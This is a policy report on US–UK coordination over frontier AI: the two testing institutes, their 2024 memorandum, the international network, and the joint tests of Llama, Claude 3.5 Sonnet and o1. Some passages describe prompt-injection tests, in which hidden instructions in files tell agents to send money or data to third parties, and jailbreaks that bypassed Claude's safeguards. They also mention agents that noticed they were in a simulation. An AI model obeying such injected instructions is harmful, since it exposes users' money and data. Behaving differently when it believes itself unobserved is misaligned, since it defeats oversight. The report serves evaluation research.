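# US–UK coordination on AI governance and the role of bilateral alliances in setting rules for advanced AI

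## What the two countries bring, and how they can coordinate

Since 2023 the United States and the United Kingdom have coordinated their policies on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each government has an institute that tests these models, and the two institutes have agreed in writing to work together. The two countries' cyber agencies publish joint security advice, their armed forces share research programmes, and in September 2025 the governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy. Almost none of these arrangements are legally binding.

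American companies build most of the leading AI models, and Britain has one of the largest government teams that examine them, so other countries have a stake in how the two coordinate. If the two governments agree on how to test a model before its release, other governments may adopt the method without having helped design it. Whether they do depends on what each partner controls, what kind of agreement the two make, and how a bilateral agreement comes to influence other countries.

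### An unequal pair

Firms in the United States and China lead most frontier AI development, as LBC noted in *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are all headquartered in the United States, and most of the computing power they use is located there or belongs to American companies.

This gives the US government power over the technology that no British minister has. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models from Anthropic, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Parliament could make British testing a condition of selling a model in Britain but has not. A developer could respond to such a law by staying out of the British market, which is much smaller than its home market.

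Google DeepMind is the partial exception. It has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, so British law applies to much of its daily work. But Google bought it in 2014, and the American parent company controls its budget, computing power and model releases. In May 2026, the US testing institute announced new agreements with developers including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

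Successive British governments have tried to narrow the gap by setting up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to back domestic firms and designating "AI Growth Zones", where data centres get easier planning approval and access to power. Results so far are mixed. OpenAI pulled out of one of the first big projects, a campus with the British cloud company Nscale, and blamed regulation and energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Britain still relies heavily on overseas technology for frontier models, though Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that the country must not rely on it entirely.

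Britain mainly brings expertise in testing to the partnership. It also has close intelligence ties with Washington through the Five Eyes alliance, which also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

### The two institutes in late 2026

The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Until July 2026 it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July, after Keir Starmer resigned, and two days later his government announced that it would break up DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and created an AI Taskforce to steer overall strategy for the prime minister. Other DSIT work went to an enlarged culture department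 and a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded for a small government unit. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. The Budget of October 2026 added £120 million, but AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* did not give the period this covers, so the new yearly budget is unclear.

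AISI examines models before and after release. Its researchers test how much a model could help with a cyber attack, whether its safeguards stop misuse, and whether it behaves as its developer intended. By the end of March 2026, the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT's annual report (2026).

Those agreements depend on consent. AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and only legislation could give it one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They also report that consent proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI, and AISI regained access only after 17 days.

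The American body sits lower in its government, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency inside the Commerce Department. Formerly the US AI Safety Institute, it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in the autumn of 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change came under an executive order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), explains that the order amends no statute and that, for now, the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one.

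CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer put the funding of Britain's AISI at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, while the Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is closer to the Associated Press estimate.

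CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, The Information reported, as relayed by CNA in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to the president's science adviser and to the National Cyber Director, whose office (ONCD) coordinates US cyber policy. Some critics told the Associated Press that this could let politics shape the centre's findings. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more influence and perhaps more money.

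CAISI cannot compel a developer either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have voluntarily agreed to let it evaluate their models before and after release. Transformer found that CAISI played only a peripheral role in the decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, even though it appears to have tested at least one of the restricted models days before the controls. The US government can therefore block a model while its own testers have little say. In Britain, AISI's technical advice reaches ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre more easily, but ministers have much less power over the companies.

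Transformer also observed that the developers' published safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about the quality of American testing, because developers choose what to put in those documents and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments.

The two institutes also have different official jobs. AISI's stated purpose is to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI, and it briefs allied governments as well as its own. CAISI also evaluates risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But NIST lists two further tasks for CAISI that have no British equivalent: guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and ensuring US dominance of international standards. CAISI's remit could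 therefore lead it both to work with Britain on a proposal for stricter testing and to resist that proposal.

Neither institute has a secure statutory basis. Burnham moved AISI between departments by announcement. A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. The House science committee had approved the bill by July 2026.

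Legislators in both countries have struggled to get information. Congress began asking in August why CAISI's reports had stopped. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. His letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), asked for a date when Parliament was sitting.

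### Which agreements bind

A treaty binds a state under international law even after its government changes, but it takes effort to conclude. An American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or legal authority to make an executive agreement, which binds internationally without that vote. A British government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. Officials who want to move faster use less formal agreements, and most US–UK work on AI is done this way.

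| Instrument | US–UK example | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Summit declaration | The Bletchley Declaration on AI, 2023 | No. It is a political commitment. |
| Memorandum of understanding | The 2024 memorandum on AI testing | Normally no. It records what governments intend to do. |
| Joint technical work | Tests of one model by both institutes | Not by itself. It needs the developer's consent, and any confidentiality contract binds its signatories. |
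| Agency guidance | Joint advice from the cyber agencies | No, unless a law, regulator or contract requires compliance. |
| Defence or intelligence agreement | AUKUS, the pact with Australia | It depends on the text. The AUKUS agreement on naval nuclear propulsion is a treaty. Pillar II, which covers AI, began with a leaders' statement. |
| Trade deal | The Economic Prosperity Deal, May 2025 | A ratified trade treaty binds. The text of the 2025 deal disclaims legal force. |

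Whether an agreement is legally binding depends on whether the governments intended to create obligations, not on its title. The Technology Prosperity Deal, for example, sounds like a trade agreement but is a memorandum of understanding. British officials signal their intent through wording, writing that "participants" "will" do things in a memorandum and that "parties" "shall" do them in a treaty. American practice relies less on such wording, and the difference has led to at least one serious quarrel. In a dispute over airport charges at Heathrow, an arbitration tribunal decided in 1992 that a US–UK memorandum of 1983 created no independent legal obligations, although the tribunal could still use it to interpret the aviation treaty between the two countries.

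A non-binding memorandum gives officials permission to share methods and findings and a reason to spend time on the other country's problems. But if one government stops cooperating, the other has no tribunal to go to. Most of the binding law in the relationship is domestic, and much of it is American, especially export controls.

### From two countries to many

An arrangement between two countries can become a wider rule by four main routes, and a single agreement may follow more than one.

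**Copying.** Other governments adopt the arrangement because it is useful or because drafting their own would take longer. In 1946 the United States and Britain signed an agreement in Bermuda on air routes, fares and capacity. It bound only the two of them, yet for decades governments used it as a model for their own aviation agreements. In AI, governments are most likely to copy the institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in 10 other countries, often supported by Britain. Access is harder to copy, because a new institute elsewhere still has to persuade American developers to let it test their models.

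**Conditional access.** A country that controls something valuable makes others accept a rule in order to get it. A 2010 US tax law required foreign banks to report accounts held by American taxpayers or lose 30% of certain payments from the United States. In 2012, Britain signed the first intergovernmental agreement to apply the law, and more than 100 jurisdictions eventually reached similar arrangements. The United States could attach similar conditions to models and chips, but Britain has far less to withhold. The method can also drive customers away. The Straits Times reported that Washington's willingness to cut off foreign access had strengthened calls in France and Germany to depend less on American models and software.

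**Adoption by a standards body.** An international organisation adopts a technical specification, and companies and regulators elsewhere then refer to it. During the Second World War, British and American screws had different thread angles, so many spare parts did not fit. The two countries and Canada agreed on a common thread in 1948, and the International Organization for Standardization later adopted it for inch sizes. AISI's free evaluation software, Inspect, could follow this path. Several national institutes already use it, including the American one. So far Inspect is a shared tool, but a formal standard would also have to specify what to measure and what results are acceptable. The two governments are more likely to disagree on those questions.

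In **brokering**, one partner negotiates a shared position with countries outside the alliance. In August 1962 the United States and Britain presented joint drafts of a nuclear test ban at the disarmament talks in Geneva. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, kept pressing both Washington and Moscow for an agreement. The three powers signed a partial ban a year later and opened it to all states, and more than 100 joined. Cavanaugh and Camilleri see AISI as well placed for such a role in technical matters because it belongs to neither of the AI superpowers. But much of AISI's value to other governments comes from early access to American models, and Washington has already interrupted that access once.

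## The Bletchley summit, the 2024 memorandum and the network of institutes

Britain and the United States announced their AI testing institutes within days of each other in the autumn of 2023, with Britain going first. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, promised an AI Safety Institute in late October and launched it a week later, at the end of the AI Safety Summit he hosted at Bletchley Park, according to LBC's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says* (2023). The institute took over the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months learning to evaluate models.

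The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the American institute during the summit, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The Biden administration placed the institute inside NIST and tied it to an executive order on AI that the president had signed earlier that week. The department expected it to work with similar institutes in allied countries, but named only Britain's.

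The British institute therefore had an American partner on the day it opened. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* also announced an agreement with Singapore to build tools for evaluating frontier models. Singapore has since led more of the joint testing than the United States has.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

On the first day of the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they accepted that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response, recognising that these might differ. They also agreed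 to support an international research network, which could include bilateral work.

The Bletchley Declaration sets no deadlines and includes no way to check compliance. It gives developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety testing and encourages them to be open about their plans, but it does not require governments to test anything. China could therefore agree to it without giving foreign testers access to Chinese models.

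On the second day, ten countries, the EU and ten companies discussed testing in more detail, without China. The governments planned to ensure that outside evaluators examined frontier models developed in their own countries, before and after release. If it was safe, they would share the results with other countries where people would use the model. They also planned to work towards common methods and explore seconding staff, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models.

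This division of labour suited the United States. The country where a model was built had the main role in getting it tested, and most frontier models were built in America. The statement also preserved the responsibilities of governments whose citizens used a model, but gave those governments no right of access to it. For most models, Britain would need either an American company's consent or results that Washington was willing to share.

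Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) found it unclear which models governments would test, or when. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants suggested voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. It also records a proposal to presume some models dangerous until developers proved them safe. The participants left these ideas for later summits.

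### The memorandum of April 2024

At Bletchley, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, had promised a formal partnership between the institutes. She and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, and it took effect immediately. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises the memorandum's "key elements". Donelan's written statement to MPs two weeks later, *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (UK Parliament, 2024), repeats most of them.

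| What the partners intended to do | What the wording leaves open | What they are known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and processes | Whether both institutes must run the same tests, and which results should cause concern | Compared methods on a public model in 2024, and later worked on common guidance with other countries |
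| Perform at least one joint testing exercise on a publicly accessible model | Which model, which tests and by when | Tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, together with Singapore, in October and November 2024 |
| Collaborate on technical safety research | Topics, money and publication | Published joint work, mainly on evaluation |
| Explore exchanges of staff | Whether any exchange has to follow | Donelan's list of work already under way includes no exchange |
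| Share information across the breadth of their activities | How much national law and contracts will exclude | Exchanged computer code and output logs during the Llama tests |
| Develop similar partnerships with other countries and work on international standards | Which countries, and through which standards bodies | Helped to launch a network of ten members in November 2024 |

The summary contains no budget or deadline, and no procedure for dealing with a partner that stops cooperating. Almost every item is worded as something the institutes "intend" to do.

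The clause on a joint exercise is the easiest to check, because it sets a minimum number of tests. It is also modest, because it calls for testing a "publicly accessible" model, which the two institutes could do without seeing any model before its release. UK AISI and US AISI went further and tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They tested Claude during a limited period of early access and gave Anthropic their findings. The published clauses did not require pre-release testing or give the institutes any way to insist on it for the next model.

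The institutes intended to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts", which limits what they can exchange. A company that lets one institute see an unreleased model can use its contract to stop that institute from passing details to the other. Export controls and secrecy laws can also prevent sharing. Both institutes depend on voluntary access from companies, so the exception for contracts probably covers much of the information each most wants from the other.

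The first clause is harder to judge. Donelan told MPs in April 2024 that the institutes were already aligning their scientific methods and developing tests for models, systems and agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks). But shared tests do not determine how a government should act on the results. The two institutes could agree on how well a model finds software vulnerabilities while their governments disagreed about whether it was safe to release. The published clauses do not cover such a disagreement.

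Raimondo expected the partnership to be the first of many. At the signing she described a global network "built through numerous linkages" between government-backed scientific bodies (*Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*). She was about to leave for that week's meeting of American and EU officials in Belgium, where the European Commission planned to set out cooperation between its AI Office and the US institute (Science|Business, 2024). Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the software company Iris.ai, warned in the same article that leaving some groups out could lead regions to take different approaches.

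### A network of ten members

Most of these links ended up in a single organisation, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, at a meeting organised by the US departments of Commerce and State. The network also announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and other material), according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024).

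Nine of the network's ten members had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley a year earlier. The tenth, Kenya, had agreed to the declaration but was not in that session. Germany and Italy had been in the session but did not join the network, and China was in neither.

The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. On testing, members planned to work towards common best practices, run joint exercises and share results from their own evaluations "as appropriate". They did not give one another access to unreleased models, and each member kept its own mandate.

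### What the joint exercises found

The network's first exercise was a test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The American, British and Singaporean institutes carried it out just before the network's launch to find out whether three institutes testing the same model would get the same result. They used standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and their experts met weekly to compare notes. The institutes knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about a modern model.

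On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore's team at first measured 89.9% accuracy, while the British and American teams measured 94.8% and 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning. The teams compared code and read the model's answers, and traced the gap to differences in the limit on answer length and in how the software extracted the final answer. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

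The gap on a reading test called SQuAD2.0 had a different cause. Some of its questions have no answer in the text, which makes it possible to check whether a model invents one. No team had made a mistake, but the American team had tried harder to bring out the model's best performance. It wrote detailed instructions, asked the model to reason step by step, and got a score of 82.7. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions and got 73.3 and 77.5.

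This is a problem for any rule that relies on test scores. Suppose two countries required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 on a test of some dangerous skill. With a gap like the one on SQuAD2.0, the same model would need safeguards in one country and not in the other, even though both had adopted the same rule and test. The countries would also have to agree on how much effort testers should put into getting a model to perform its best.

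Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. Members mainly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, crime and intellectual property, and included attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke each language then checked the grades. They found errors, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, although the automatic grades had looked fairly consistent across languages. A government that relied on automatic grading could therefore think a model safe in a language where its safeguards were weak.

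In the cybersecurity part, the British institute ran a public benchmark called Cybench and a test France had developed. This time the members agreed on their prompts in advance and used Britain's Inspect software from the start, which shortened the review, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This is one of the few places where a lesson from one exercise visibly changed how members carried out the next.

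American involvement had already shrunk. The network's report names the United States only among the members that gave input and analysis on the cyber tests. Australia's Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) includes no American body in its list of participating institutes and offices.

The third joint testing exercise, on AI agents, appeared in July 2025, when the network met in Vancouver. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The list of participants includes every member of the network except the United States.

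For the fraud and leaks tests, members translated 156 tasks from English into eight other languages and gave them to two unnamed models. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a third party. The software tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no real consequences.

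*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model handled 46% of the tasks safely on average and the smaller one 23%. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best results had reached about 99%, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed. The low figures also overstate the danger, because testers counted it as a failed safety test when an agent failed at an ambiguous but harmless task because it could not work the tools. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

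The results on automatic grading are more useful to other testers. Two AI models judged the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers disagreed with the better judge in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language. In one task, an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. The human reviewers marked the request as malicious, but the AI judges classified it as harmless. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation, which makes it harder to know how they would act outside one.

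All three exercises examined testing methods. Their reports warn against using the scores to judge particular models, and no government has published a decision based on them.

### A new name and a British coordinator

In December 2025 the American institute, by then called CAISI, hosted a meeting of the members in San Diego. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted in its headline that the new name dropped the word "safety".

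The new name fitted American policy. Washington had removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, now CAISI, six months before. Britain had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name. NIST's consortium of outside companies and universities dropped "safety" in 2026, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Neither government has said that the Americans asked for the network's name to change. The Americans would not have needed to ask, since CAISI had just hosted the network's meeting and the network had an obvious reason to avoid a word that CAISI no longer used.

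The two governments describe the network differently. Narayan, the British AI minister, presented it as a way to build public trust in AI through shared evaluation. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the network and says CAISI takes part in order to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also promised that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests there.

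So far this difference has not prevented technical agreement. In early 2026 the members published their shared view that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members had not settled how much detail to publish when a method could help someone misuse a model, or how to test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it.

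The network met again in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed its first guidance document, meant for independent organisations that test AI. It covers the choice of benchmarks, the conditions for comparing two evaluations, and ways to bring out a model's full ability, all of which had caused trouble in the Llama exercise. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the guidance builds most notably on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's document on benchmark testing.

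American activity in the network has been uneven in 2026. CAISI did much to shape the network's written guidance, which may influence other countries more than another round of tests would. But the institutes of Singapore, Canada and France wrote the three papers accompanying the guidance, and the United States was missing from the last published joint exercise. CAISI's future contribution is also uncertain, because in June the administration stopped it from publishing its own assessments. Britain coordinates the network but cannot make any member contribute.

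### What other countries copied

The bilateral partnership was arguably the model for the network. The memorandum committed both countries to seek similar arrangements elsewhere, and Raimondo predicted a wider network on the day she signed it. Seven months later the two institutes ran the pilot exercise with Singapore. The network's plans for joint tests, shared methods and exchange of results resemble clauses in the memorandum.

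The US–UK memorandum looks more like an early, detailed application of the plan made at Bletchley than the origin of the network. Eleven participants, counting the EU as one, had already planned shared methods, secondments and an exchange of results at Bletchley, five months before the memorandum. Britain's agreement with Singapore dates from the same time as its first agreement with the United States. The network's mission statement builds on a declaration that governments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and does not mention the memorandum.

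Other governments more clearly copied the British institute, a testing body without regulatory powers. Japan opened its own AI Safety Institute in February 2024, before Britain and the United States signed their memorandum. Canada and South Korea followed in November. Britain had promised at Bletchley to help other countries develop their own testing, and it later made separate agreements with Canada, Norway and the EU. The British institute may also have influenced the American one, but the two were announced so close together that officials in both countries were probably planning them at the same time.

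Other governments copied the British institute only in part. The network admits "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, so a country can join without creating a new body. A more important difference is that the EU's AI Office, unlike the British institute, enforces binding rules on general-purpose models under the AI Act. The network gives these bodies a common way to measure models, and each government decides what to do with the results.

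The bilateral partnership gave the network working experience and American backing. CAISI's predecessor was a founding member, so the network included the government with the most influence over frontier developers. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, called the network one of the "most tangible policy innovations" of the AI summits. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, argued for linking the network to the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly's 193 members established. That would give countries outside the network, including China, some say in what its members measure, but not early access to models.

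## Joint tests of AI models by the two institutes

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two unreleased AI models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings. Unlike the pilot exercise on Llama, these tests involved no other country and needed the developers' permission.

Both models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. AISI has since adopted much harder tests. By 2025, both institutes were also working with developers on safeguards for months at a time, instead of testing each model once before launch.

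### How the institutes got access

In June 2024 the British institute, at first working alone, tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the American institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model*. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that the testers had only shallow access, since Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper. He warned that testers with such access could miss dangerous abilities that users, with far more time, might later find.

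In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Each institute therefore relied on its own arrangement with the developer. NIST announced that the American institute planned to send both companies suggestions for safety improvements "in close collaboration" with the British institute.

### Testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet

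US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe how the first joint test worked. Staff began with a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand to find faults in their set-up that might be lowering the model's performance. They then adjusted their instructions and software, ran the full tests, reviewed the results and wrote up their findings. Anthropic received the initial findings before it released the model on 22 October. The report became public on 19 November, four weeks after the release.

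The report says only that access lasted "a limited period". It acknowledges that a longer test with more resources could have reached firmer conclusions, and that users would probably find new ways to improve the model's performance and get around its safeguards.

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two consulted each other on methods and on how to interpret the findings, so "joint" overstates how closely they worked together. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) put the word in quotation marks and described the testing as parallel.

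Only the American results on biology were published. The British institute said it was not publishing its findings "at this time" and gave no reason. Withholding them may have been justified, because detailed results in this field could help someone misuse a model. But without them, outsiders cannot check whether the two institutes agreed about one of the most serious risks.

In many of the tests, the model acted as an agent. The testers' software sent it a task description and a list of tools, and the model replied with an action, such as a command to run. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record, and prompted the model for its next step. This repeated until the model finished the task or reached a limit, which was 100 messages in the American hacking tests.

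### What the two tests found

The institutes tested o1 in much the same way and published their report on 18 December, 13 days after OpenAI released the model. The table gives the main results for both models. The figure in brackets is the score of the best older model that the institute tested alongside it. In the three rows on hacking, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

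| Test, and which institute ran it | Human yardstick | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 public hacking challenges (US) | Time taken by the fastest human team | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking challenges at non-expert level (UK) | Difficulty as rated by experts | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking challenges at apprentice level (UK) | Difficulty as rated by experts | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
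| MLAgentBench, improving machine-learning models (US) | The best human result counts as 100% | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering (UK) | Time an expert would need | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning (UK) | Time an expert would need | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| LAB-Bench, five sets of biology questions (US) | Scores of PhD-level experts | Slightly above experts on one set, level on one, below on three | Level with experts on one set, below on four |

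**Hacking.** Both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. The American institute took its 40 challenges from public competitions, so it knew the fastest human team's time for each one, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In both tests, no model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes.

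The British institute used 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately, which a model is less likely to have seen during training. Experts rated each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it. A "non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an "apprentice" has worked in security for one to three years. The institute cautioned that the tasks did not necessarily resemble the real work of such people.

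British staff also tried helping Claude with tasks it had failed, to find out how much help it needed. In one difficult challenge, Claude regularly identified two of the three weaknesses in the target but could not exploit the third, even with hints. This kind of test is slow, but it is closer than an automated test to how a criminal might use a model.

Allowing ten attempts makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell when an attack has failed and try again. It also raises the scores. On a single attempt, Claude solved 26.5% of the American challenges on average.

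Many of the gaps between models were too small to mean much. The first test included 14 British challenges at apprentice level, so Claude's lead of 36% to 29% came from a single task. It trailed on Cybench, 32.5% to 35%, also by one task.

The two institutes got different results for o1. In the American test, o1 was the strongest model, solving every challenge that any of the others solved and three more, all in cryptography. In the British test, it scored below the upgraded Claude at both levels, although the British institute considered most of these differences within the margin of error. A government that had seen only one set of results could have misjudged how o1 compared with its rivals. It is unclear from the reports why the results differed, because the institutes used different tasks and adapted their agents separately.

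One British figure is also uncertain. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put o1's apprentice-level score at 46% in the summary of their report and 36% in the detailed results. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also gives 36%, which is probably correct.

The American institute tested Claude on biology with 1,166 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, covering DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory procedures, and the figures and tables in scientific papers. On sequence questions, Claude scored below the human experts when it worked unaided, but slightly above them when it could use standard software for analysing sequences. The experts could use such tools too. Earlier tests that gave models no tools may therefore have underestimated the models' abilities.

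For o1, the American institute rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of picking one. The scores of o1 and most of the other models fell, which suggests that they had been getting some questions right by ruling out the wrong options. But many of o1's wrong answers were only off by one, and the automatic marking gave no credit for them.

The US institute also asked o1 each of the 33 cloning questions 20 times and took its most common answer. Scored this way, o1 matched the experts, although it had scored below them on single answers. The institute said it was still uncertain how o1's biological abilities would translate into real risks, and that watching people do laboratory work with and without a model's help would be a better guide.

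**AI development.** Both institutes tested whether a model could help build other AI systems. In the American tasks, the agent had to improve a machine-learning model, for example one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. Claude's average was higher than its predecessor's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude and o1 each solved only about 2% to 5% of the British machine-learning tasks, and neither completed the longest, which takes a human expert about six hours.

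The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude, using jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Both routinely got past the safeguards, and the British institute concluded that a determined person could too. It added that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. The institutes did not decide which requests a model should refuse, because companies disagree on this, as do the United States and Britain.

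### What the results were for

Neither test could stop a release. Both reports warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe or unsafe to release, and neither government had set a score that a model had to stay below. The findings went to the companies, which decided what to do with them. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* does not mention any change Anthropic made as a result, even though both institutes had bypassed the model's safeguards before its launch.

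The companies' own publications added little. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* records that the joint test took place. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety document released with the model, mentions the institutes' work but notes that the card does not include it, so customers could not read the findings on launch day.

The institutes tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. It often made mistakes when using tools or formatting its answers. The testers added simple ways for it to recover from errors, but these mistakes may still have lowered its scores. In one set of British tasks, where some of the tools were deliberately faulty, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The British institute said it did not have enough time to estimate the upper limit of what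 o1 could do.

### Inspect, the shared software

The clearest method the two tests shared was Inspect, the free evaluation software that AISI released in May 2024. An Inspect evaluation consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for attempting them, and a way of scoring the results. A tester can swap in another model and leave everything else the same. Inspect also logs each attempt, so another team can check whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because the software broke.

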